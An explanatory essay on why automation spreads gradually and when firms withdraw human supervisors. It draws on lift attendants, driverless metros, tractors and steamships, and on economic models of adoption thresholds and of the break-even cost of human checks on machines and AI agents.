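# Why Automation Spreads Gradually and When Its Human Supervisors Are Withdrawn

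## Two delays: from invention to use, and from use to running unsupervised

Automation, the transfer of a task from people to a machine, usually involves two delays. New machines tend to work alongside older methods for years or decades before most potential users have them, and employers often keep paying someone to watch a machine that can already run alone. Economists, historians, psychologists and engineers have proposed cost, people's wish for control, customers' tastes and law as reasons for these delays.

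The passenger lift went through both delays. John Clark, a Boston engineer, applied for a patent on push-button control in 1886, and five years later Andrew Coyle of Washington, D.C., designed a lift that needed only one press of a button to go to the chosen floor and stop there, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. In 1895 Cyprien Mailloux patented controls for lifts "intended to be operated by unskilled persons". But attendants kept their jobs for decades. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* reprints a 1954 passage from *The New Yorker* about big new buildings whose lifts were mostly automatic by design. Attendants would go on running them until the owners thought the tenants were brave enough to push the buttons.

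### Four dates

A single figure for "the delay" does not distinguish between four dates in an automated system's history: when it first works, when it is widely used, when its supervisor seldom needs to act, and when its owner withdraws the supervisor. A supervisor here is a person whose job is to watch, approve or override the system.

Even the date when a system first works has to be chosen carefully. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the automatic lift to about 1900 and counts more than fifty years until the public was comfortable with it. But Coyle's lift could serve only one passenger or group at a time, because a switch under the car floor cut off the call buttons while anybody was inside. Push-button lifts of that generation suited private houses and small apartment buildings. According to a later instalment of Elevator World's *The History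 of Operatorless Elevators*, engineers at the manufacturer Otis did not apply for a patent on an attendant-free system for a whole bank of lifts until 1925. So for large, busy buildings, the delay up to 1954 was about thirty years rather than sixty.

By 1954 new office buildings had reached every date except the attendant's withdrawal: the lifts worked, owners were buying them in quantity, and the attendant had little to do that a passenger could not. The dates can also come in a different order. The owner of a private house could do without an attendant from the day the lift was installed, long before such lifts were common. The date when a supervisor seldom needs to act is the hardest to find, because no one announces it. It has to be worked out from a record of how often the supervisor stepped in, and few employers kept one before machines began to log their own operation.

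### Adoption, diffusion and coexistence

Adoption is a firm's or a person's decision to start using a technology. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. Plotted against time, the share of adopters usually traces a stretched S: a slow start, a steep middle, a flattening top. The common mathematical form is the logistic curve,

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))),

where F is the share that has adopted by time t, K is the ceiling (the share that will ever adopt), m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and b sets the steepness. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, so a technology with b = 0.2 needs about 22 years. The shape alone does not reveal the cause. News passing from user to user produces an S, and so does a falling price that reaches first the users who gain most from the machine and later the rest.

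Metro trains with no staff aboard began running in 1981 and are still spreading. Thirteen cities had at least one such line in 2000 and sixty had one in 2023, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international association of public transport operators. Those sixty are about 30% of the 202 cities with a metro, but the automated lines make up only 11% of the world's metro length, because a city is counted even if only one of its lines is automated. The automated length grew by 75% between 2020 and 2023, which implies a share of roughly 7.5% at the start of that period. It is unclear whether 11% after four decades is early or late in the spread of these trains, because the data so far don't show what share they will eventually reach.

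Across the world's metros, old and new methods coexist, although about 70% of the cities with a metro still have no fully automated line. Banking is the better-known case of this coexistence. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) quotes the economist David Autor on cash machines, whose number in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Bank tellers numbered about 500,000 in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010.

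Automation much more rarely eliminates an occupation entirely. Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* reports that James Bessen of Boston University followed the 271 occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010 and could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the lift operator. This test is strict, because an occupation that loses nine-tenths of its workers still counts as surviving. American mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition explains part of that fall.

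More often automation is partial, meaning that a machine takes over only some of the tasks in a job. In one of Otis's 1925 elevator designs, the attendant still pressed the floor buttons for passengers, worked the doors and started the car, while the machinery stopped it. Partial automation can even increase the number of people in the job, so headcount is a poor guide to how far automation has gone. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, writes employment in an industry as L = D(p)/A, where D(p) is the quantity that customers buy at price p and A is output per worker. Better machines raise A and lower p. If the lower price makes D grow by a larger factor than A, L rises. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry employed more people even though each yard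 of cloth took far less labour.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a supervisor's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person is in the loop when each action waits for their approval, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. People are out of the loop when no one watches or approves individual actions, although someone may still repair faults or read reports afterwards. Withdrawing supervision means moving to an arrangement with less human checking.

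The same worker can hold two of these positions within a few minutes. London's Victoria line opened on 1 September 1968, according to TfL's *Victoria line celebrates 50 years of serving London* (2018). Google Arts & Culture's *The Victoria Line* explains that its drivers closed the doors and pressed two start buttons, and the train then ran itself to the next station. The driver was in the loop for every departure and on the loop while the train was in the tunnel. Londonist notes that Underground trains still carry an operator in this dual role more than half a century later.

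Two industries have set out such steps as official scales. The scale for cars comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, and NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, summarizes it in *Levels of Automation*. At Levels 0 to 2, the person drives and monitors the road. A Level 0 car offers only warnings and emergency interventions, a Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 car helps with both. At Level 3, the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver inside a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none on any road in any conditions. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation ...*, places Waymo's driverless taxis at Level 4.

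The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for supervision, because the system takes over what engineers call fallback, the job of dealing with a failure or with conditions outside the system's design. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, which leaves fallback to the person in the driver's seat. A Level 4 feature in a marked-out city centre handles fallback itself, so it has to bring the car to a safe state even after a complete power failure.

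Metro engineers use grades of automation (GoA) to describe which functions staff perform and which are automated. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), published by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the international table. At GoA 1 a driver runs the train, and signalling equipment keeps trains apart. At GoA 2 the equipment also guarantees a safe speed, but staff remain responsible for acceleration, braking and watching the track ahead, even where a machine does the driving. At GoA 3 the system drives and monitors the track for obstacles, while someone aboard handles emergencies and perhaps the doors. At GoA 4 the system does all of this, though staff in a control centre may still manage emergencies.

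The two scales line up roughly as follows.

| What the person does | Position | Driving level | Train grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | Operates the machine directly | 0 | GoA 1 |
| Drives with help, or watches throughout | On the loop; for train departures, in the loop | 1–2 | GoA 2 |
| Stays aboard to take over or to handle emergencies | Between on and out of the loop | 3 | GoA 3 |
| Need not be aboard, within a set area or line | Out of the loop, often with remote staff | 4 | GoA 4 |
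| Need not be aboard, anywhere | Out of the loop | 5 | No equivalent, since a metro keeps to its own track |

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that the SAE levels remain the prevalent scale for cars, although they do not always meet the needs of drivers, manufacturers and policymakers. Their main weakness for studying supervision, shared by the Grades of Automation (GoA) used for trains, is that they describe a system's design rather than how people supervise it in practice. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns levels by the role that the design expects of a person, so a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver". Trains, by contrast, can carry staff whom the design does not require. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in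 1987, is technically capable of unattended running, according to the Office of Rail and Road, yet operates at GoA 3. Community of Metros' *Research*, a digest of studies for a group of metro operators, describes lines that meet the full GoA 4 specification but still carry an attendant on every train, for customer service among other reasons, which the researchers call "Attended GoA4". UITP's figures on automated lines may therefore overstate how many trains run without staff aboard.

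### Four ways to lose a supervisor

The simplest way to withdraw a supervisor is to abolish the post, as building owners eventually did with lift attendants. A supervisor can also move to a remote desk. On unattended metro lines, staff in control centres deal with incidents from a distance. The Community of Metros researchers found that these lines are generally more reliable, but that incidents can be harder to manage when they occur. The car industry has followed, and the 2021 revision of the SAE standard added terms for remote support, according to SAE Mobility Media's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*.

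An employer can also keep the supervisor but add more machines to watch. A person who moves from watching one vehicle to watching ten can give each at most six minutes of attention an hour, although the job title stays the same. Remote assistance, in which staff help automated vehicles from a distance, usually uses similar ratios.

Finally, a supervisor may stop paying attention. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for the decline in attention that occurs when a system rarely fails. The engineering blog Safe Autonomy argues that cars which steer themselves through junctions but rely on a driver as backup are "essentially guaranteed to create driver complacency". This is a prediction, and measurements would be needed to show how large the effect is. If it is right, supervision can end while the supervisor is still employed and legally responsible.

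### The rival explanations

Some supervisors stay because they catch mistakes the machine still makes. These cases must be ruled out before asking why people keep supervisors they do not need. There are four competing explanations for the remaining cases, and they lead to different predictions.

If cost and the need to reorganise work determine how fast automation spreads, large users and those paying high wages should automate first, new sites should automate before old ones, and employers should withdraw a supervisor once the checking costs more than the losses it prevents. The metro figures fit the prediction about new sites. According to UITP, the recent growth came mainly from openings in Asia-Pacific, where cities are building most of the world's new lines.

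Perceived control is a person's belief that they, or another human, can affect what the machine does, whether or not the belief is true. If perceived control determines the length of the delay, reassurance should speed adoption even when the machine has not changed. Henn credits recorded voices and a big red stop button with calming lift passengers. But a stop button gives passengers real control as well as the feeling of it, so the lift example doesn't show which of the two calmed them.

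Customer demand, unlike fear, would be expected to keep an attendant even on a line that everybody trusts, because passengers may like having someone to ask for directions. If law or labour agreements keep supervisors in place, we would expect them to leave abruptly when a rule or contract changes, and to stay on across a border where the same machine runs under different rules.

In practice, the explanations are hard to separate. In 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, wanted to make driverless trains a condition of funding for London's transport authority. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, has since rejected them, saying they would cost billions of pounds a line, according to the BBC's *No driverless Tubes, London mayor says*. The drivers' union Aslef had already vowed in 2014 to "go to war" over the idea. Either the cost or the union's opposition might have been enough to stop the project, so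 the outcome alone doesn't show which mattered.

Separating the causes takes several kinds of evidence. Economic theory can show that a delay is consistent with sensible decisions and which costs would have to change to end it, but not how large those costs are. Historical records cover all four dates for a technology, which no experiment can do. But there are few cases, and strikes, wages and public opinion often change in the same years. Adoption statistics measure how fast and how far a technology has spread, but they rarely show why. As with the metros, they may also count what equipment can do rather than how people run it.

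Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by giving one group a control that another lacks, but they are usually short and have little at stake. Surveys reach more people, but what people say they want may differ from what they later pay for or tolerate. Field records, such as intervention logs and accident reports, come closest to the supervisor's actual work, but they are most plentiful where a supervisor is still present. Operators also choose which routes and tasks to run unsupervised first, so a good record without supervision may partly reflect easy conditions.

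## Economic theory: why a better technology does not replace the old one at once

At any given time, a new machine may cost less than the old method for some users and more for others. Most economic explanations of slow adoption start from this difference, and they hold even if every user is well informed and calculates correctly. A rival explanation is that adoption spreads somewhat like an infection, as people hear about the machine from those who already have it.

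### The adoption threshold

Paul David, an economic historian, proposed the standard model in 1966 to explain why farmers in the American Midwest were slow to buy the mechanical reaper before the Civil War. A horse-drawn reaper saved labour on every acre it cut, but it cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, so farmers with the most wheat bought first. David (2003) recalls the argument in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. For the reaper to spread to smaller farms, farmers there had to hear about it, but it also had to become cheaper relative to harvest wages, and Cyrus McCormick had to improve his 1834 design, as he did in a patent of 1845.

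In general terms, a user i who produces q_i units a year adopts when

s × q_i > c,

where s is the saving per unit and c is the machine's yearly cost. The adoption threshold, the output above which the machine pays, is c/s. Suppose a machine costs $120,000 a year and saves $3 a unit. It pays above 40,000 units. If its cost falls by 20% a year, the threshold drops to 32,000 units after one year, 25,600 after two and 20,480 after three. Higher wages have the same effect, because they raise the saving: at $4 a unit, the original machine would pay above 30,000 units.

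The S-shaped curve comes from the distribution of firm sizes. An industry typically has a few very large firms, many mid-sized ones and some small ones. As the threshold falls, the few largest firms adopt first, then the many mid-sized ones, then the small ones. If F(q) is the share of firms that produce less than q, the share that has adopted is 1 − F(c/s). David shows that if firm sizes follow a log-logistic distribution, which is a common one, and the threshold falls at a steady percentage rate, the result is exactly the logistic curve. Its steepness b is the rate at which the threshold falls multiplied by a measure of how closely the firms cluster in size.

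The table continues the example for an industry whose median firm makes 10,000 units a year, with the clustering measure set at 2.

| Year | Threshold (units a year) | Share of firms that have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 6% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 13% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 27% |
| 6 | 10,486 | 48% |
| 8 | 6,711 | 69% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 84% |
| 12 | 2,749 | 93% |

Adoption takes just under ten years to climb from 10% to 90%, even though no firm makes a mistake. If the firms were more unequal, with a clustering measure of 1, the climb would take nearly twenty years with the same machine and the same falling price. A slow curve is therefore poor evidence that a technology is disappointing. David points out that in this model the steepness of the curve does not indicate how profitable the machine is.

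### Waiting for a cheaper machine

The example took the machine's yearly cost as given, but much of that cost may be the value the machine loses as better or cheaper ones come out. David and Olsen included this loss in a 1984 model of automation equipment.

Take a machine priced at $400,000, an interest rate of 5% and an expected price fall of 20% over the coming year. A firm that waits a year keeps $20,000 in interest and pays $80,000 less for the machine, but it goes without a year's savings. It should buy now only if

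B > k × (r + g),

where B is the yearly saving, k the price, r the interest rate and g the expected yearly fall in price. Here the machine has to save $100,000 a year. If the firm expected the price to stay where it was, $20,000 would be enough.

If the machine saves $3 a unit, the expected fall in its price raises the output needed to justify buying now from about 6,700 units a year to about 33,300. A firm making 20,000 units would save $60,000 a year, a 15% return on the purchase price, but would still do better to wait. It would buy after about two and a third years, once the price fell below $240,000. Uncertainty is another reason to wait, because a firm that can't resell the machine can't recover its money if the savings are smaller than expected.

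Renting a tractor does not avoid the cost of obsolescence. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) notes that an owner who expects better tractors to reduce the value of their own will charge a higher rent to make up for the loss.

Fast improvement can thus delay purchases, and adoption may jump when buyers decide that the improvements are over, even though the machine itself has not changed. David also points out that manufacturers learn to make a machine more cheaply by making more of them, so the price fall that buyers are waiting for depends partly on other buyers not waiting.

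### Adoption by contact

The older tradition in economics attributed the delay to missing information. It began with Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of each state's corn acreage planted with hybrid seed and related the steepness of the curves to how much farmers stood to gain. He explained that some states started late because seed companies had to breed separate varieties for local soils, climates and pests, and they served the most profitable areas first. Farmers in Alabama had no suitable seed for years, so suppliers caused part of the national delay.

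Griliches gave no reason for using the logistic curve except that it fitted. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield, who was studying industrial equipment, supplied one. If P is the share of firms that already have the machine and firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). If a fixed fraction of such meetings leads to adoption, then

dP/dt = n × P × (1 − P),

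and the solution is the logistic curve with steepness n. Growth is slow at the start because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because there are few people left to tell. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who adopt without any prompting from earlier users, for example because of advertising. The Bass model is dP/dt = (p + nP)(1 − P), where p is the rate of unprompted adoption. Setting p to zero gives Mansfield's equation.

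Both models produce the S-curve, so yearly adoption figures cannot be used to tell which is right. Finding that profitable machines spread faster does not help much either. Stokey (2018) reports in *Technology Diffusion* that profitability and the cost of adoption explain the speeds of twelve industrial innovations very well, but Mansfield expected that too, reasoning that good news is more persuasive.

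Records of individual users are more useful. If thresholds explain the delay, the smallest adopter each year should be smaller than the smallest the year before, adoption should stall when wages fall or the machine's price rises, and many non-adopters should already know the machine well. If lack of information explains it, users' neighbours and trading partners should adopt next, and a demonstration campaign should speed up adoption even when prices stay the same. These records can still mislead, because large firms tend to have more contacts and neighbouring farms share the same soil and wages. The best evidence would be a sudden change in price with no change in information, or the reverse. A government wastes money on demonstrations if non-adopters already know that the machine would lose them money.

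### How the old technology holds on

The old method has several advantages over a new one that both models leave out. One is that its owners have already paid for it. Suppose an old machine costs $5 per unit of output to run, while a new one costs $3 per unit to run and $2.50 per unit to buy. The owner of the old machine compares $5 with $5.50 and keeps it until it wears out. A firm building a new plant has to buy one machine or the other. If the old type costs $1 per unit to buy, its total is $6 against $5.50 for the new type, so the firm chooses the new one. If costs determine how fast automation spreads, new sites should therefore automate before existing ones.

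In shipping, the other advantages slowed the switch from sail to steam for most of a century. Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025), in *From Sail to Steam*, collected nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915 from the arrivals columns of a local newspaper. Steam cut travel times by 61% to 70%. The first steamship in their sample dates from 1825, but steamers did not make up nearly half of the ships until the 1870s, and somewhat under a fifth were still sailing ships in 1910.

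The reason was coal, which a steamer had to buy and then carry in space that could have held cargo. *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, a transport-geography page, estimates that coal for an Atlantic crossing took up about 40% of the cargo space of a steamship built in 1855. Longer voyages made this worse. *Coal and Canvas* (Kaukiainen, 2004) cites estimates by the economic historian C. Knick Harley that, in the early 1870s, carrying a million ton-miles of cargo by steam cost £100 on a 1,000-mile voyage, £111 on a 5,000-mile voyage and £114 on a 10,000-mile voyage. That rise is only 14%, but it came on top of a fuel bill that sailing ships did not have.

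Distance therefore played much the same role as firm size does in the threshold model, except that steam took over the short routes first and then progressively longer ones. In 1865 the longest route on which steam could compete for bulk cargo was the Mediterranean fruit trade, at roughly 3,000 miles. Better engines and boilers then extended the range, and the Suez Canal, opened in 1869, brought South Asia within reach. Henning and Trace date steam's final dominance on long-distance routes to the 1880s.

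Meanwhile sailing ships were improving, with coppered hulls, better rigging and faster designs. Improvement in an old technology prompted by a new rival is called the "sailing-ship effect", and writers on technology often assume that steam prompted these improvements in sail. *The "sailing ship effect"* (Mendonça, 2013) found no such effect among sailing ships, because sail modernised before steam was a serious competitor. *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2023) found in a new statistical analysis that the effect did occur. Either way, the improvements delayed the changeover. But if the 2023 paper is right, forecasts of a changeover based on the old technology's current costs will usually be too early, because competition will bring those costs down.

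For a time, steamships even created work for sailing ships. Steamships on long routes refuelled at coaling stations around the world, and sailing ships were the cheapest way to bring coal to those stations. *The Collier Problem* quotes an estimate that the P&O line needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamships.

### Tractors, horses and wages

In 1920 American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 they had about 3 million, and tractors had taken over most of the work, though the motor car also displaced many horses. Economists long puzzled over why farmers didn't buy tractors in the 1920s at the later rate, since a mid-size tractor cost about as much then, after inflation, as it did in the 1940s and 1950s. One threshold study of the Corn Belt concluded that in 1929, for every farmer with a tractor, there was another who should have had one.

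Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether a model without ignorance, credit problems or indivisible machines could explain the gradual spread of tractors. In their model, farmers can rent everything and choose the cheapest mix of inputs each year. Given actual wages, prices, interest rates and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960, the model closely tracked the number of tractors, including its S-shaped growth.

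In this account, two things slowed the tractor's adoption. Early tractors were poorer machines, and an index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm labour was also cheap, as real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled only between 1940 and 1950. Horses took more labour to work with than tractors, so they became more expensive to use when wages rose. The model gives about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and the shortfall is severe if quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

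As demand for horses fell, they also became cheaper, which in principle should have slowed their replacement. Earlier research had emphasised this effect, but Manuelli and Seshadri found that fixing horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changed the result, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using one. Cheaper inputs can prolong the use of an old technology only if they make up a large part of its cost.

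Tractors also spread first where they suited the work, a pattern that national averages do not show. In *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, Rinehart (2024) describes a first wave of adoption in the wheat states of the Great Plains in the 1920s and a second in the Corn Belt in the 1930s. Early tractors could not do all of the horses' work on a corn farm, so farmers who bought one still had to keep horses and had less to gain. General-purpose tractors removed that obstacle in the 1930s.

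Manuelli and Seshadri take the improvement of the tractor as given, so they do not explain why it took manufacturers decades. Their result suggests that farmers were not unduly slow to buy, given the tractors on sale and the wages they paid.

### Complementary changes

A tractor could replace a team of horses in the same field, but many machines become profitable only after other equipment, skills and routines have changed. The standard example is the electric motor, which David described in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners who electrified early often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, an arrangement called group drive. The bigger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then do without the shafts, build lighter single-storey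 factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

Rinehart quotes David's judgement that factory electrification "did not acquire real momentum in the United States until after 1914-17", more than thirty years after the first central power stations opened. In the decade after 1919, productivity growth accelerated by about five percentage points. Buteau reports in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that David found a correlation between this acceleration and the installation of secondary motors. The correlation is consistent with David's account but does not prove it, because expanding industries would have built more new factories, which are likely to be more productive for several reasons besides their motors.

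Steamships required changes to ports and to the shipping business. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues describe how Barcelona removed nearly two million cubic metres of sediment between 1870 and 1875 so that large steamers could enter the port. Joint-stock companies replaced small partnerships because steamers cost more to buy, and shipping agents took over much of the business that captains had handled themselves. A comparison of steamships with sailing ships would not include the cost of these changes.

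In 2022, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguished point solutions from system solutions. A point solution fits into an existing task without changing the work around it, as when a bank uses AI to detect fraudulent payments. A system solution is worthwhile only if the organisation redesigns the work around it. Their example is an online shop that sends goods before customers order them, which would need a new way of handling returns, among other changes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, apply the distinction to automation generally, with AT&T's telephone switchboards as their main case. Washing machines replaced hand laundering and required few other changes, whereas barcode scanners, which shops began to adopt in the 1970s, needed stock-control software, trained staff and suppliers willing to print the codes.

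The classification is not always obvious, even in hindsight. Feigenbaum and Gross give hybrid corn as an example of a technology that spread quickly because it required no dramatic changes in farming. David writes that the same seed required fertiliser tanks, extra water, weed control and enough credit to survive a bad harvest. Both may be right, since a farm that already had most of these could treat the seed as a point solution, while a farm without them could not. In that case, the cost of complementary changes also varies between users and should be included in the threshold. A firm that would have to spend $60,000 a year on retraining and new software to use the $120,000 machine needs 60,000 units to justify it, instead of 40,000.

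### Jobs that are partly automated

The same interdependence exists inside a single job. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) summarises a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which the whole production process fails if any one step fails. Kremer named the model after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them, so improving one task raises the value of doing the others well.

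Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied this to automation in 2026. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reports their finding that automation comes in lumps because workers reallocate their time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better.

In an invented example, a job has three tasks, and flawless work on all of them is worth $100,000 a year. A worker who divides the day among all three does each at a quality of 0.5, which rises to 0.6 with two tasks and 0.9 with one. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.9 and costs $25,000 a year.

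| Tasks automated | Overall quality | Value a year | Value minus machine cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| One | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 | $32,400 | $7,400 |
| Two | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | $72,900 | $22,900 |
| Three | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | $72,900 | −$2,100 |

An employer who tried the machine on a single task would lose money and conclude that it was not worth having, even though automating two tasks together is profitable. The worker keeps the last task, although the machine was far better at it than a worker who had all three to do. Automating that task too would be profitable if it saved the employer the worker's wage and the wage was above $25,000. So a machine that does every task in a job better than people, when the tasks are compared one at a time, may still take over only part of the job.

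*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* reaches a similar result by considering the order of tasks. It argues that firms may automate a whole chain of neighbouring steps at once, so the share of a job's steps exposed to AI can be a misleading guide to what will happen to the job. These theoretical results show that automation can pause for a long time and then jump even if machines improve smoothly, but they don't show how common such jumps are.

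### Fitting the delay after the fact

The main objection to all these models is that they can fit any delay. If an economist assumes some distribution of user sizes, there is always a path for the threshold that exactly reproduces any adoption curve that only rises. David himself writes that "all sorts of diffusion paths can be rationalized" in this way. Adding complementary changes makes a delay even easier to explain, because few firms record what reorganisation cost them, so an economist can always assume it cost enough to account for the delay.

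Griliches was open to the same criticism. When rural sociologists objected that farmers also cared whether hybrid corn was compatible with their existing practices and beliefs, he replied that such things affected its profitability. That may well be true, but if profitability includes everything a farmer might care about, any decision is consistent with it, and so it cannot explain why one farmer waited and another did not.

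Economists can test a threshold model by measuring the ingredients of the threshold independently and then checking the model against facts not used to build it. Manuelli and Seshadri did some of this. Their model also predicts farm employment and land prices, and its predictions correlate with the actual figures at 0.73 and 0.67. The test is only moderately hard, because they chose the model's parameters to match the stock of tractors in 1910 and 1960. For tractors, that left only the path between those years to predict. Farm employment also fell steeply over the period, and two series that both fall steeply will correlate fairly well whatever the cause. The model also predicts a faster decline in the number of horses after 1940 than actually occurred.

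Alan Olmstead objected in 1975 that David's threshold model of reaper adoption used average acreages. Jones (1977), in *"The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870": Comment*, quotes his complaint that, without further assumptions about how farm sizes varied around the average, it was possible under the model that no farmer would have gained from an early reaper before 1860. Olmstead and Rhode (1995) later examined who had bought the early machines and found that a surprisingly large number of buyers had small farms. The threshold model rules this out if each farm decides alone, but farmers shared reapers or hired them out in local markets, so several small farms together could supply enough acreage to make one machine profitable.

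## Economic theory: when it stops paying to keep a supervisor

The threshold models compare a machine with the old method. A firm deciding whether to keep the machine's supervisor has to compare the cost of a check with the losses it prevents.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a supervisor is in the loop, approving each of a machine's actions. Let e be the machine's error rate, L the loss from an error that gets through, D the detection rate (the share of errors the supervisor catches) and c the cost of checking one action. On average a check prevents losses of D × e × L, so a firm that wants to keep its costs down retains the supervisor while

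D × e × L > c.

The break-even error rate, at which a check costs as much as the losses it prevents, is

e* = c / (D × L).

A check that takes ten minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour costs $5. If an error costs $10,000 and the clerk catches 60% of errors, each error checked saves $6,000 on average, so checking breaks even at one error in 1,200 actions. Each check prevents an average of $60 in losses when one action in 100 is wrong, but only 60 cents when one in 10,000 is.

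The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,200 |
| The firm bears only 30% of the loss | 1 in 360 |
| The clerk catches only 20% of errors | 1 in 400 |
| Customers pay $2 more per action if a person checks it | 1 in 2,000 |
| Customers pay $1 more per action if no person is involved | 1 in 1,000 |

The second and third rows give similar figures for different reasons. A clerk who catches few errors is worth less to everybody, so withdrawing that clerk sooner wastes nothing. A firm that bears only 30% of the loss, with the rest falling on customers or bystanders, withdraws the clerk too early. At one error in 600, for instance, a $5 check prevents $10 of damage on average, but only $3 of that would have fallen on the firm. If the error rate halves every year, this firm drops the check about 1.7 years before its total benefit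 falls below its cost.

A firm can also make the opposite mistake and keep the clerk too long. If an error does $10,000 of damage but would cost the firm $20,000 in fines and lost business, the firm keeps the clerk until errors fall to one in 2,400. A firm may also keep a clerk as someone to blame. Suppose it pays the full cost of an unsupervised machine's errors but only half the cost of errors that a person approved. A clerk who catches 20% of errors then saves the firm as much as one who catches 60% and shifts no blame.

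The last two rows of the table add a term for customers' tastes. If customers pay v more per action to have a person involved, the firm keeps the supervisor while D × e × L + v > c. When v alone exceeds c, the firm keeps the supervisor even if the machine never fails, as with an attendant whom passengers like to have around. If v is negative, perhaps because customers value privacy, the firm withdraws the supervisor sooner. Experiments are needed to measure how much people will pay for human control.

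Two complications make the rule harder to apply. Supervisors sometimes block correct actions, and if this happens once in 1,000 actions and costs $1,000 each time, it adds an average of $1 to the cost of each check. Firms may also underestimate the error rate if they count only the errors their supervisors catch. If supervisors catch 60% of errors, a true rate of one in 1,200 looks like one in 2,000, so the firm will withdraw the supervisor too early unless it finds the missed errors some other way.

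A firm can withdraw supervisors gradually by applying the rule separately to different actions. In the example, it would stop checking actions that risk $1,000 once the error rate fell to one in 120, but keep checking those that risk $100,000 until it fell to one in 12,000. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) sets out a similar calculation for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Its cost formula implies that a step should go to a person when the extra cost of human handling is less than the chance of an error multiplied by a penalty. The formula has no detection rate, so it assumes the person is always right. In the example, a clerk who caught every error would move the break-even error rate from one in 1,200 to one in 2,000.

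### When the supervisor decides how hard to look

So far the detection rate has been a fixed number, but a supervisor can study a result or glance at it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, leave that choice to the worker. In their model, a worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to an AI system, and s, the effort put into checking the result. Both lie between 0 and 1. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, so the probability of success is

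p = (1 − d)p_w + d × p_a + d(1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w,

where p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(s) is the detection rate at effort s. The three terms cover tasks that the worker does by hand, tasks that the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker catches and corrects.

The worker chooses the checking effort that maximises what Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus:

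Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ)p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s).

Here b is the worker's gain from success, ℓ the worker's loss from failure, C_w the effort of doing the task by hand and C_v(s) the effort of checking. This is the break-even rule in another form: the error rate times the value of catching an error times the detection rate, minus the effort of checking. But the gains and losses are now the worker's own, and they may be much smaller than the employer's.

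In the default example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, with b = 8, ℓ = 6 and C_v(s) = s. Doing the task by hand costs 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency. The detection rate is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's ability to check. For a worker with β = 0.5, the surplus is 2.8φ(s) − s.

This worker always hands the task over, because that saves 2.5 in effort and lowers expected reward by only 1.4. The first bit of checking effort returns 5.6α per unit of cost, so a worker with α below about 0.18 does not check at all.

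| Checking ability α | Effort s | Share of errors caught | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 75.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% |

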